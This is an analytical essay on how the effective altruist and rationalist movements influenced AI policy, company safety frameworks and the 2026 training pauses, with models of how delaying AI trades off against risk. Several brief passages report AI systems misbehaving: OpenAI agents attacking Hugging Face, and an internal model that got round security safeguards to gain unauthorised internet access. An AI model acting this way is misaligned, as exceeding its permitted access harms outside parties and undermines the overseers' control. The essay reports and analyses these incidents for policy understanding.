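If you start undecided and find something three times as likely under A as under B, the odds become 3 to 1, or 75% for A.

Two explanations can also be right about different parts of the same decision. For example, a crisis might explain why a government acted in a particular month, while a think tank's influence might explain which policy it picked.

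### The UK AI Security Institute

In March 2023 the British government dismissed existential risk as improbable in a white paper on AI. In April it announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, mainly to build up Britain's own AI capability. The same month Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, warned in the Financial Times about a race to "God-like AI". By the end of June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, announced an international summit on AI safety and put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in 2025.

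People and organisations close to effective altruism were involved throughout. Three of the four partner organisations the taskforce announced in September 2023 had received money from effective altruist donors, including $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy for the Center for AI Safety. Matt Clifford, who prepared the summit for Sunak, urged the audience at an effective altruist conference in London to consider joining the government, though officials said he was not part of the core movement. According to TIME, he led the negotiations at the summit, where 29 nations signed a declaration and nine companies agreed to let government institutes test models before release.

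At least four explanations are available:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak wanted Britain to lead in technology | Money for British AI, with or without a safety purpose | The money came before the turn to safety |
| ChatGPT alarmed politicians | Sudden interest in 2023 after years of little | Lobbyists whom ministers had long ignored got a hearing |
| The movements changed the agenda | A turn to catastrophic risk, with help from the movements' experts | Both followed Hogarth's appointment |
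| AI companies wanted a friendly regulator | Testing by agreement, without a power to block releases | Companies agreed to testing at the summit |

The movements don't explain the money well, because the government first meant to spend it on building AI. They don't explain the timing well either. Haydn Belfield, an effective altruist at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said that think tanks like his had been petitioning the government for years and that he wasn't sure they had got any better at it. He had good reason to claim success, so his doubt is fairly good evidence. Years of pressure can't by themselves explain a sudden change, and the obvious new factor was ChatGPT.

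Sunak's wish to promote British AI and public alarm about chatbots don't fully explain the policy he chose. Neither gave him a particular reason to pick a chairman who worried about superintelligence, or gave the taskforce a particular reason to choose so many partners with the same few donors. These choices may reflect how few other people in 2023 knew how to test a model for catastrophic risks, though most of those who did know could do this work because the movements' donors had paid for it.

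The institute's structure, however, came from the 2023 taskforce, which British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* says the government modelled on the team that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. That team had its own budget and was willing to take risks quickly.

Without the movements, Britain would probably still have had an AI taskforce in 2023, but it would have spent more of its money on building AI. The effect on AI's timetable was small either way, because £100 million was small compared with the companies' budgets and the institute relies on their cooperation. The institute's main benefit is probably that a government now employs people who can check what the companies say about their own models.

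### California's SB 53

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in 2025 they recommended making companies disclose more. Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed that September. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers.

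The framework requirement follows a practice that Anthropic started in September 2023 and 11 other companies have since adopted, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI. The paper describes these company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and European rules. Anthropic (2026) also claims to have helped inform the American laws. Both sources have a reason to think company frameworks matter, but the text of SB 53 supports them. Wiener's law defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's control, an idea that the rationalists had spent two decades spreading. Legislators who began with their constituents' complaints about AI would more likely have written about jobs, privacy or deepfakes.

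But the movements' support can't explain why SB 53 passed, because they also supported the bill that failed. SB 53 required much less, and the governor's own experts supported it. Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, has noticed the same pattern in policy discussions, where he finds it much easier to get a law that requires what AI companies already do than one that requires something new. People from the movements supplied much of the content of SB 53, and industry opposition kept the burden on companies small.

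As a result, the law hardly slows anyone down. It requires no pause and no particular safeguard, and Karnofsky says no government has come close to requiring either the most ambitious precautions or a halt under certain conditions. 80,000 Hours thinks the bill Newsom vetoed gave many policymakers their first exposure to the main questions in AI governance.

### Promises to stop

Company promises are the best-documented link between the movements and a decision. In 2023 Karnofsky, then still at Open Philanthropy, worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to devise and promote *responsible scaling policies*. A company with such a policy decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and states what safeguards it must have before going further. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might require better protection against theft and filters that block the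 relevant answers. That year Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that he was spending much of his time on getting companies to adopt such policies, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.

His later account, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), is close to conclusive evidence of influence on Anthropic's policy. The spread to other companies is harder to explain. OpenAI published a similar framework three months after Anthropic. It could have been imitating Anthropic or responding to the British government, which had meanwhile asked leading companies to set out their safety policies for its summit. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they chose themselves. Companies that adopted frameworks afterwards may have been copying Anthropic or keeping their commitments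 to governments.

Anthropic never had to pause under its policy, but the policy changed what the company built. In May 2025 it could no longer argue convincingly that its newest model would be little help to a novice trying to make chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on stronger safeguards. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to prompts designed to defeat safeguards without a policy very like this one. He is unsure whether this was worth the effort.

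On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge to pause. Karnofsky had argued for the change for about a year and led it. He gives several reasons:

- Tests could not show when a model had crossed a threshold. More than nine months after switching on the new safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from weapons was high, or that it was low.
- The next thresholds would have required protection against theft by governments, which no company could achieve in time without stopping for perhaps years.
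- Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds would have badly damaged the company, so staff felt what he calls an "enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't.
- If Anthropic stopped alone, its competitors would see an opportunity and carry on.

A less charitable explanation is that Anthropic kept the promise while doing so required little sacrifice and dropped it when it was about to require a great deal. Both explanations predict a change early in 2026, because the company's leaders thought they had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Both are also consistent with Anthropic keeping the safeguards it already had.

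METR's first description of responsible scaling policies, in 2023, suggested that companies leave themselves a way out if less careful rivals rushed ahead. Williams and Freund found a very narrow exception of this kind in the first version of Anthropic's policy and a much broader one in the second. This gives some support to Karnofsky's claim that a long voluntary pause was never a core goal, and makes it less likely that he invented the reasoning in 2026. However, a LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that almost every Anthropic employee he spoke to called the policy an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. Williams and Freund say Anthropic gave the impression that the policy was a binding pledge and failed to correct it. People may have joined or defended the company because of a promise that the policy's main designer was not relying on.

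Williams and Freund were at first quite negative about the change. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model, and worry that other companies will use it as an excuse. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to one the company would break. The replacement commits Anthropic to publishing regular reports on its models' risks and a list of safety goals that the company calls non-binding. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows four more revisions by 8 July.

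### Letters asking for a slowdown

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded, published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, that month.

No laboratory announced a pause. In May, Altman told the Senate that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. This is almost no evidence that the letter influenced OpenAI, because he was about as likely to say it without the letter. OpenAI had only just released GPT-4 and needed time to prepare a successor anyway, and Altman had criticised the letter. The letter probably had more effect on politics, because it added to the alarm that preceded Sunak's change of mind.

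The next important letter came in July 2026, when employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group takes this to mean controlling when companies in a country, or in the whole world, develop AI above a given level of capability. The employees asked for the means to slow down, which was a smaller request than the one in 2023, and they were harder for executives to ignore.

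Dario Amodei took up the phrase two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he said that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He said that two things had convinced him, the first being AI's rapid advance since about the summer. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another that Saturday.

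The shared phrase is good evidence that the employees' letter reached Amodei, but weaker evidence that they changed his mind, since he could have come to the same conclusion on his own and borrowed their phrase for it. It is also unclear how much the effective altruist and rationalist movements contributed to the letter. Many people have entered AI companies through the movements' programmes, but nobody appears to have counted how many of them signed.

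### What caused the pauses of 2026

By August 2026 the leading companies already seemed to have slowed down. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag. One cause was a security incident. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Siegler suggested that a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before release was another possible cause. The plan gave companies a reason to be careful whether or not they worried about AI causing human extinction.

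OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models again in September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that this incident caused the pause. If it did, there was perhaps a 90% chance that the pause would begin within a week of the incident. If years of argument caused the pause, it might have begun in any week of the year, so the chance was about 2%. Even prior odds would then become 45 to 1 in favour of the incident.

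But incidents were common in 2026. If a new one occurred about every three weeks, a pause unrelated to any of them would still have had about a one-in-three chance of starting within a week of one. That lowers the odds to 2.7 to 1, still in favor of the incident as the explanation for the date.

Ordinary security concerns only partly explain why OpenAI stopped training, since most companies that find a security hole repair it and keep working. Stopping makes more sense if OpenAI's staff saw a model getting round its safeguards as an early sign of losing control. The rationalist and effective altruist movements had taught a generation of AI researchers to see it that way. However, fear of lawsuits or new laws could have led to the same decision, so it is uncertain how much the movements contributed.

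Anthropic's delay is a better test of the movements' influence, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed *pretraining* its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. It also stopped using each new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving over 100 more.

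Advertising is a better explanation for Anthropic's announcement of the delay than for the delay itself. Anthropic had joined the stock market 11 days before the announcement, and its existing products stayed on sale. Its shares rose about 7% that day, although funds that track an index also had to buy them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or could check the new one. But it also notes that Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, among the risks to investors, and concedes that the legal penalties for false statements there are a reason to believe something really moved. A company inventing a delay for publicity would probably not have first described it as a risk to its revenue.

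Anthropic's connections to effective altruism are consistent with the delay, but they were at least as strong in February, when the company dropped its pledge to pause. Karnofsky wrote then that he did not expect such a policy to make any leading company slow down much on its own. Between February and November, the pace of AI progress and the frequency of model misbehavior changed. I therefore think events mostly explain the timing of all these pauses, and the movements partly explain why companies treated those events as reasons to stop and work on safety.

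The pauses were short. If Anthropic supplied a quarter of frontier progress and pretraining supplied half of that share (both numbers are invented), a six-week delay would hold back transformative AI by about five days, or less if Anthropic caught up later. Moving 150 people out of capabilities work could matter as much. If new hires eventually replaced half of them, the formula used earlier for recruits gives a delay of five or six days. By comparison, all of MATS's graduates in capabilities work might have sped AI up by two days. The move would also add more than a tenth to the AI safety workforce that McAleese counted in 2025.

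A law could slow AI development far more. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. If transformative AI is four model generations away, these waits would add 8 to 12 months at most, and probably much less, because people and older models would keep working during each wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is far too little, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

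In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster and says the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI.

For now, the American government relies on a voluntary accord with six companies. On 3 December it set dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, the companies are to hire outside auditors and announce controls that "monitor the alignment of models" and keep the models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. "Alignment" is the movements' word, but the controls are meant to prevent what went wrong that summer.

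### The political cost

The movements' most public political failure was at OpenAI, where Karnofsky had gained a board seat through Open Philanthropy's grant. In 2021 Karnofsky left the board and Helen Toner, who had also worked for Open Philanthropy, joined it. On 17 November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director with effective altruist ties, lost their seats.

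The evidence that Altman's firing was an effective altruist attempt to stop AI is weak, though many people saw it that way. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI blamed a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about safety or the pace of development, but Altman was running the company again by then. Whatever the directors intended, the movements lost the influence that Open Philanthropy had hoped to gain with its grant within a week of the firing.

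Accelerationism predated the crisis, though the crisis gave its supporters a good story. A month earlier, the investor Marc Andreessen had published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and others started Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who wanted stricter AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Its backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. A year later, on the day Anthropic announced its delay, Brockman and Altman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

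The movements helped create the target their opponents chose, so some of this spending is a response to their success. But the industry would have fought regulation in any case. European officials proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021 as a fairly ordinary product-safety law, and OpenAI lobbied to weaken it too. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* notes that Altman went from calling regulation "essential" before Congress to lobbying against a minor safety provision in fifteen months. 80,000 Hours reports, without endorsing it, the more specific complaint that the field has made political agreement harder by becoming associated with liberal politics.

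Other critics think the movements are too close to the industry. They allege *regulatory capture*, in which companies end up controlling the rules meant to restrain them. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reported an investigation that found a risk of private interests unduly influencing the British taskforce. Andrea Miotti of the safety company Conjecture called effective altruists "very subservient to the AI companies", and thought this came from how closely the two groups mixed. ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) records that Sunak later sought a paid position as a senior adviser to Anthropic. When Amodei called for legislation in November 2026, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let them keep everyone else out. Freedom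 Bunker's hostile account, *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), takes its title from his verdict.

Michael Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered the charge of regulatory capture in 2023. He said that people inspired by effective altruism had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many of the organisations Open Philanthropy funded supported strong regulation over the industry's objections. The dispute over SB 1047 supports him, because OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. They should have welcomed it if the largest companies wanted the movements' rules as a barrier to competitors. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits the capture theory better, but that law does little to keep small developers out because it exempts them from most of its duties.

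The AI Now Institute also objects that in 2023, talk of extinction often pushed present harms out of policy debates. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on ordinary readers in their survey experiments, but the complaint could still be true of legislators, because parliamentary committees have limited time.

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge and doesn't call himself an effective altruist, made the charge of regulatory capture that is hardest to answer. He opposed lending staff from existential-risk organisations to the government because nobody could trust them to regulate fairly companies they were so closely connected to. That distrust would remain even if every one of them gave honest advice. This conflict of interest will also get harder to avoid, because much of the new money for AI safety is likely to come from people who own shares in Anthropic.

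## How much a change in AI's arrival date matters

One training programme may have shifted the arrival of transformative AI by a few days, and the companies the movements helped start may have shifted it by some months. The harm or good from these shifts depends on what people would have done with the extra time and how many would have died while waiting for AI.

### What an extra year is good for

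Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. She accepts that even huge efforts might delay AI by only a couple of years, but thinks those years could matter a lot. Safety research and policy work would continue in the meantime. Relations between countries also change, so a government that refuses to cooperate this year might agree next year. Public opinion can shift even faster, as it did when Covid spread in February 2020, and public support for slowing AI might make a longer delay possible. Each year of delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and people would need to use only a tiny fraction of them well for the delay to help.

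Events since her essay support her view of how much can change. Britain had an AI safety institute within a year, and by McAleese's count the AI safety workforce nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. But people were largely reacting to ChatGPT and the models that followed. If AI progress had stopped in 2023, politicians and students would have had much less to react to, so a year of delay would probably bring less of this kind of change than a year in that period did.

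### From time to risk

Suppose that each year of delay lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. Nobody has measured this number, but it is what you would get if the risk were 10% and a year's work removed a tenth of it. Call the number b, and let R be the amount by which a programme's other effects, such as its graduates' research, reduce the risk. Then:

**change in risk = b × acceleration in years − R**

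If b is one point, two weeks of acceleration adds about 0.04 points of risk (14/365) and two years adds 2 points. Suppose the risk is 10% to begin with. A programme that causes two weeks of acceleration then makes the world safer only if its other effects cut the risk to below 9.96%. A movement that caused two years of acceleration would have to cut it to below 8%.

| Acceleration | b = 0.1 | b = 1 | b = 3 | b = −0.5 |
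|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.02 | −0.003 |
| 2 weeks | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| 3 months | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.125 |
| 2 years | 0.2 | 2 | 6 | −1 |

The figures are percentage points of added risk. If a year's work always removes a tenth of the risk, the first three columns correspond to total risk estimates of 1%, 10% and 30%. In the last column, delay makes catastrophe more likely, so acceleration makes the world safer even if the programme does nothing else. RLHF's effect of a few days or weeks falls near the top of the table, and guesses about the AI companies' effect range from the top to near the bottom.

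Most disagreements about delay are about which column is right. People who think b is negative usually cite either overhang or rivals.

### Overhang

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Chips would keep improving, so companies could train much larger models as soon as the ban ended.

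AI Impacts looked for the same pattern in other technologies and found none. The nearest cases raised in the discussion of the LessWrong version, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, were land speed records, where any catching up did not last, and the American navy between the world wars, though the other great powers' navies showed nothing similar. This is some evidence against a large rebound, but AI may be unusual because a company with the money and chips can train a model ten times larger almost at once, while nobody can make a car ten times faster just by spending more.

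According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction on computing power leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or companies find a way around it, and only if progress can then return to roughly where it would have been. A history without the rationalists and effective altruists would not involve such a restriction, but its AI boom might have started later and grown faster because chips were cheaper, which is a milder kind of overhang.

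Even if AI progress rebounds after a delay, the rebound might not cancel the delay's benefit. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* calls the rebound a second-order effect and says people should doubt by default that it outweighs the delay itself. The delay backfires only if the rebound is so fast that researchers have made less progress on safety by the time AI reaches a given level than they would have without the delay.

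Delaying transformative AI could do harm if the last stage before it arrives is much more useful for reducing risk than earlier stages. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* suggests that a temporary slowdown might delay powerful AI but shorten this "crunch time". Suppose that AI is due in six years and that the last two are crunch time, when researchers can study models that are nearly dangerous. If each early year of work cuts the risk by 0.3 points and each year of crunch time cuts it by 2, the total reduction is 5.2 points. Now suppose that a two-year pause delays AI by only one year, because companies make up the other. If half of that catching up happens in crunch time, crunch time lasts only 18 months and the total reduction falls to about 4.7 points, so the pause does harm even though AI arrives a year later. With the same one-year delay, the pause would be beneficial if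 it shortened crunch time by less than about nine weeks.

So overhang can make b negative, but only if late time is worth several times as much as early time and the rebound uses up much of that late time. The first condition is plausible, but the second is much more doubtful for delays of a few weeks, which leave little to catch up on.

### Rivals and cautious developers

Grace also lists objections that the blogger Scott Alexander had collected. One is that if people in the AI safety community try to slow AI down, they will mostly slow the United States, and someone else will build it first. Another is that criticising companies will discourage the friendliest and most careful ones. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* thinks that a single company or country stopping would have little effect on the race and would help the least responsible competitors most.

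Grace answers that people assume they are in an arms race without checking. In one of her games, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. But if anyone builds, there is a chance d that both players lose ten units instead. Her payoffs imply the following:

- If the other player holds back, building is worth 9 − 20d on average and holding back is worth nothing, so it pays to build if d is below 45%.
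- If the other player builds, building is worth −1 − 10d and holding back is worth −10, so it pays to build if d is below 90%.

Below 45%, then, each player should build regardless of what the other does, and above 90% neither should build. In between, each does best by copying the other, so an agreement to hold back would last as long as each player trusted the other to keep it. Grace made up the payoffs, so these percentages don't apply to real AI, but the game shows that a rival is a good reason to hurry only if you think AI is fairly safe.

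More surprisingly, another of her models favors putting everything into safety, even though that cuts your chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. In this model, an AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in mediocre values. Your rival puts everything into speed and would handle success slightly worse than you. But half of your safety work also helps the rival, and making the rival's AI half safe is worth more than a 50% chance of winning with an unsafe one.

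That result depends on the rival using your work. If the rival used none of it, putting everything into safety would achieve nothing. Published research on training methods probably spreads easily between companies, but a company's habit of testing carefully before release does not. Grace claims only that it is far from obvious whether one should go faster or slower.

### What delay costs the living

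Her examples of successful restraint show that caution can do serious harm. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year. If advanced AI could cure most diseases, delaying it might lead to far more deaths than that.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever exist. He estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10 trillion stars, that each could support 10 billion people, and that every second's delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny share of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point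 would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, 0.04 percentage points of extra risk is as bad as a delay of about 400,000 years, which far outweighs the benefit of AI arriving two weeks earlier.

On this view, delay could still be a mistake if it became permanent. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. A one-year pause that cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point but had a 1% chance of becoming a permanent ban would gain roughly nothing. Grace finds the fear of a permanent halt hard to take seriously. The fear is reasonable for a strict worldwide ban, but it hardly applies to the weeks that a movement gains or loses by training people.

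Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching now would raise life expectancy even with a 96% chance of killing everyone.

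The choice is less stark if waiting makes AI safer. In his model, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year cuts the risk by more than

**m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁**

where m₀ is the yearly chance of dying now (1/40), m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400) and p is the current risk of catastrophe. The first term stands for people who die waiting for a launch that would have saved them. The second gives credit for the year that everyone else lives in the meantime. If p is 10%, a year's delay has to cut the risk by at least 2.2 points, and one point is not enough.

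His recommendations therefore depend heavily on the starting risk. If each year of work removes a tenth of the risk, he recommends launching immediately when the starting risk is 5%, waiting eight months when it is 20%, and waiting more than nine years when it is 50%.

The model probably overstates the cost of a short delay. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but too many deaths at the start. By Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day, 62 million people die each year, or about 0.8% of the population. Using that rate changes the answer, as the table shows for a current risk of 10%:

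| Who counts, and what AI would do for them | A year's delay must cut risk by |
|---|---|
| People alive now, who would live 1,400 years | 2.2 points |
| The same, but they would live only 60 years | 0.6 points |
| People alive now, who would live 1,400 years, with today's actual death rate | 0.6 points |
| All future generations | 0.0000001 points |

If a year's delay cuts the risk that AI kills everyone by one percentage point, even someone who cares only about people alive today might prefer a short delay. Speeding up AI by two weeks would save at most 2.1 million people who would otherwise have died in those weeks, assuming a 10% chance that AI kills everyone anyway. The extra 0.04 percentage points of risk would mean about 3 million more deaths on average. These totals are close enough that a modest change in either assumption would reverse the result. Longer delays would also be worse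 per year, because more of the people alive today would die each year as they get older.

Bostrom considers several refinements. If life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer, people should be more willing to hurry. If they prefer a safe short life to a gamble on a very long one, they should wait somewhat longer. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, so anyone who gives priority to the worst off should favour an earlier date.

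In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls *Optimal timing for superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His age, 58, ought to make him favor speed more than most people do, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic expected people to quote it in support of a vague sense that acceleration is desirable. A commenter defending the paper conceded that counting only existing people was not necessarily the correct approach, but thought it could be one part of a more plausible view.

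Someone who counts future generations also has a reason to hurry, because AI might prevent other catastrophes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off danger of launching AI against the danger that builds up each year from other causes. The best time to launch is roughly when another year of waiting would add as much risk from those causes as it removed from AI. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent from AI could be a rational gamble. If pandemics, wars and other disasters that AI could prevent had a 0.2% chance each year of ending civilisation, b would fall from 1 to about 0.8. It would become negative only if those other dangers exceeded the yearly benefit of preparation.

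### The argument for Mechanize

Matthew Barnett relied on both of the assumptions that favour speed when he defended his start-up, Mechanize. He emphasised people alive today and thought the long-term harm was too small to outweigh their gains. If he is right that delay hardly reduces the risk, his conclusion follows for anyone who mainly cares about existing people. For someone who gives future generations even modest weight, it follows only if delay doesn't reduce the risk at all.

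One commenter in Leong's discussion thread accepted that accelerating AI might make sense if it were a long way off, because it would be better to have AI before biotechnology caused a catastrophe. But the commenter thought AI was already advancing very quickly, so they wondered why Barnett didn't wait to see whether progress stalled.

Another participant thought the existential risk was low, perhaps as low as 1 in 1,000, but still high enough to make acceleration a mistake. At that risk, delay could never save more than 0.1% of the people now alive, while about 0.8% of them would die in each year of waiting. Acceleration would clearly be better for people alive today. The case against it works only if the loss of future generations counts for a great deal, in which case eliminating a risk of 1 in 1,000 would be worth a delay of a million years. Barnett and this critic could therefore disagree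 about Barnett's company even if they agreed on every fact.

### Early months and late months

A month gained or lost in 2015 may differ in value from one gained or lost just before transformative AI arrives. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once a company has a system capable of AGI but has not yet released it widely, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help them. He guesses that progress would be very rapid for some weeks or months, still fast for about a year, and then much slower once the easier problems were solved. He therefore advises developers to move quickly until they have such a system and then pause briefly before using it fully.

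He favors hurrying through the earlier stage because people are dying. Early research reduces the risk at least a little, so someone who cares mostly about future generations would hurry only if it made the later pause longer or more useful.

The harm from an early acceleration depends on whether safety progress requires time with each generation of models or simply calendar time. If the whole history of AI happened three months earlier, researchers would still have the same time with each generation, including the last and most informative. They would lose three months from the beginning, when there was little to study. Laws and training programmes, however, take a certain number of months whatever models exist. If a field grows by 40% a year, as McAleese estimated for AI safety, about 8% of all its work to date was done in the latest three months, and bringing AI forward by three months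 would lose that work. The loss would be smaller if the same event also brought researchers into the field early, as ChatGPT seems to have done.

In principle, a short pause near the end could make up for a long acceleration near the start. If an extra month early on cuts the risk by 0.03 points and a month with the finished system cuts it by 0.5, two days at the end do about as much as a month at the beginning. But speeding AI up early doesn't guarantee a pause later, which requires a company willing to stop and rivals far enough behind. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead for extra precautions, because the pause would end automatically when a competitor caught up. He also says that the leading companies are only a few months apart. The movements' early acceleration would therefore look better if it had given a careful company a long lead than if it had mainly produced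 several closely matched companies.

Grace mentions a related argument for waiting, which is that if cautious people can slow AI by only a fixed amount, they should save their "slowing budget" for the end. Bostrom adds that people who see a pause come too early might decide it was pointless and refuse the next one. But Grace thinks a year's delay could win over enough people to make further delays possible. Nobody has good evidence on whether an early delay reduces or increases people's willingness to slow down again.

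### Differential progress

The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the dates. *Differential progress* means speeding up the work that makes AI safer relative to the work that makes it more dangerous. If a programme brings transformative AI forward by 10 days and the necessary safety research forward by 30, that research will be 20 days further along when AI arrives than it would have been otherwise. A programme that delays AI by 10 days but safety research by 30 leaves the world less prepared.

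An older example concerns *brain emulation*, which would copy a human brain in software. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, sets out when it would be better to promote brain emulation before other kinds of AI. The conditions include doubting that people can solve the problem of controlling AI unaided, expecting the two technologies to arrive at about the same time, and not being too worried about a second dangerous transition, from emulations to AI. Language models have since advanced so much faster than brain emulation that the two technologies now look unlikely to arrive at about the same time, so the plan has lost most of its appeal.

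Medicine is a more useful case today, because it affects how much people lose by waiting for AGI. Grace thinks narrow medical AI systems could provide some of the longer life that people hope for from AGI. Bostrom gives an example in which medicine cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with the same risk of dying that they now face in less than 10. Faster medical progress would therefore weaken the best argument for speeding up AGI.

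The movements' defenders say that without the movements, AI would have arrived later but the world would have been less prepared for it. Suppose that because of the movements, AI arrives in four years instead of four and a half, and that 1,000 people work on safety throughout. Together they do 4,000 years of work. Without the movements, the field would have needed about 890 people to do as much in four and a half years. If the field would have been much smaller than that, the movements increased the total amount of safety research even though they sped up AI.

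Without the movements, the field of AI safety research probably would have been much smaller, since few companies or universities paid for such work before the movements' donors did. But governments and the public also lost the six months, and without the movements they would have had less warning but more time. The comparison also doesn't show that the acceleration itself did any good, since the world would have been even better prepared with both the researchers and the extra six months. Having both may not have been entirely possible, because the conference that spread Yudkowsky's warnings also introduced DeepMind's founders to their first large investor.

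## How to decide when the net effect could be good or bad

Someone who runs a fellowship has to decide whether to run it again long before anyone can know how much the two movements sped up AI. The decision depends on what participants will do years later and what other people will do because of them. Philosophers and charity evaluators have studied decisions like this, mostly about aid to poor countries.

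### Flow-through effects

Flow-through effects are the indirect consequences of helping someone, such as what a child saved from malaria later does for other people. In GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (2013), Holden Karnofsky argued that these effects could be larger than the direct benefits, because people who become healthier and richer tend to solve other problems. He saw this as another reason not to take cost-effectiveness estimates literally.

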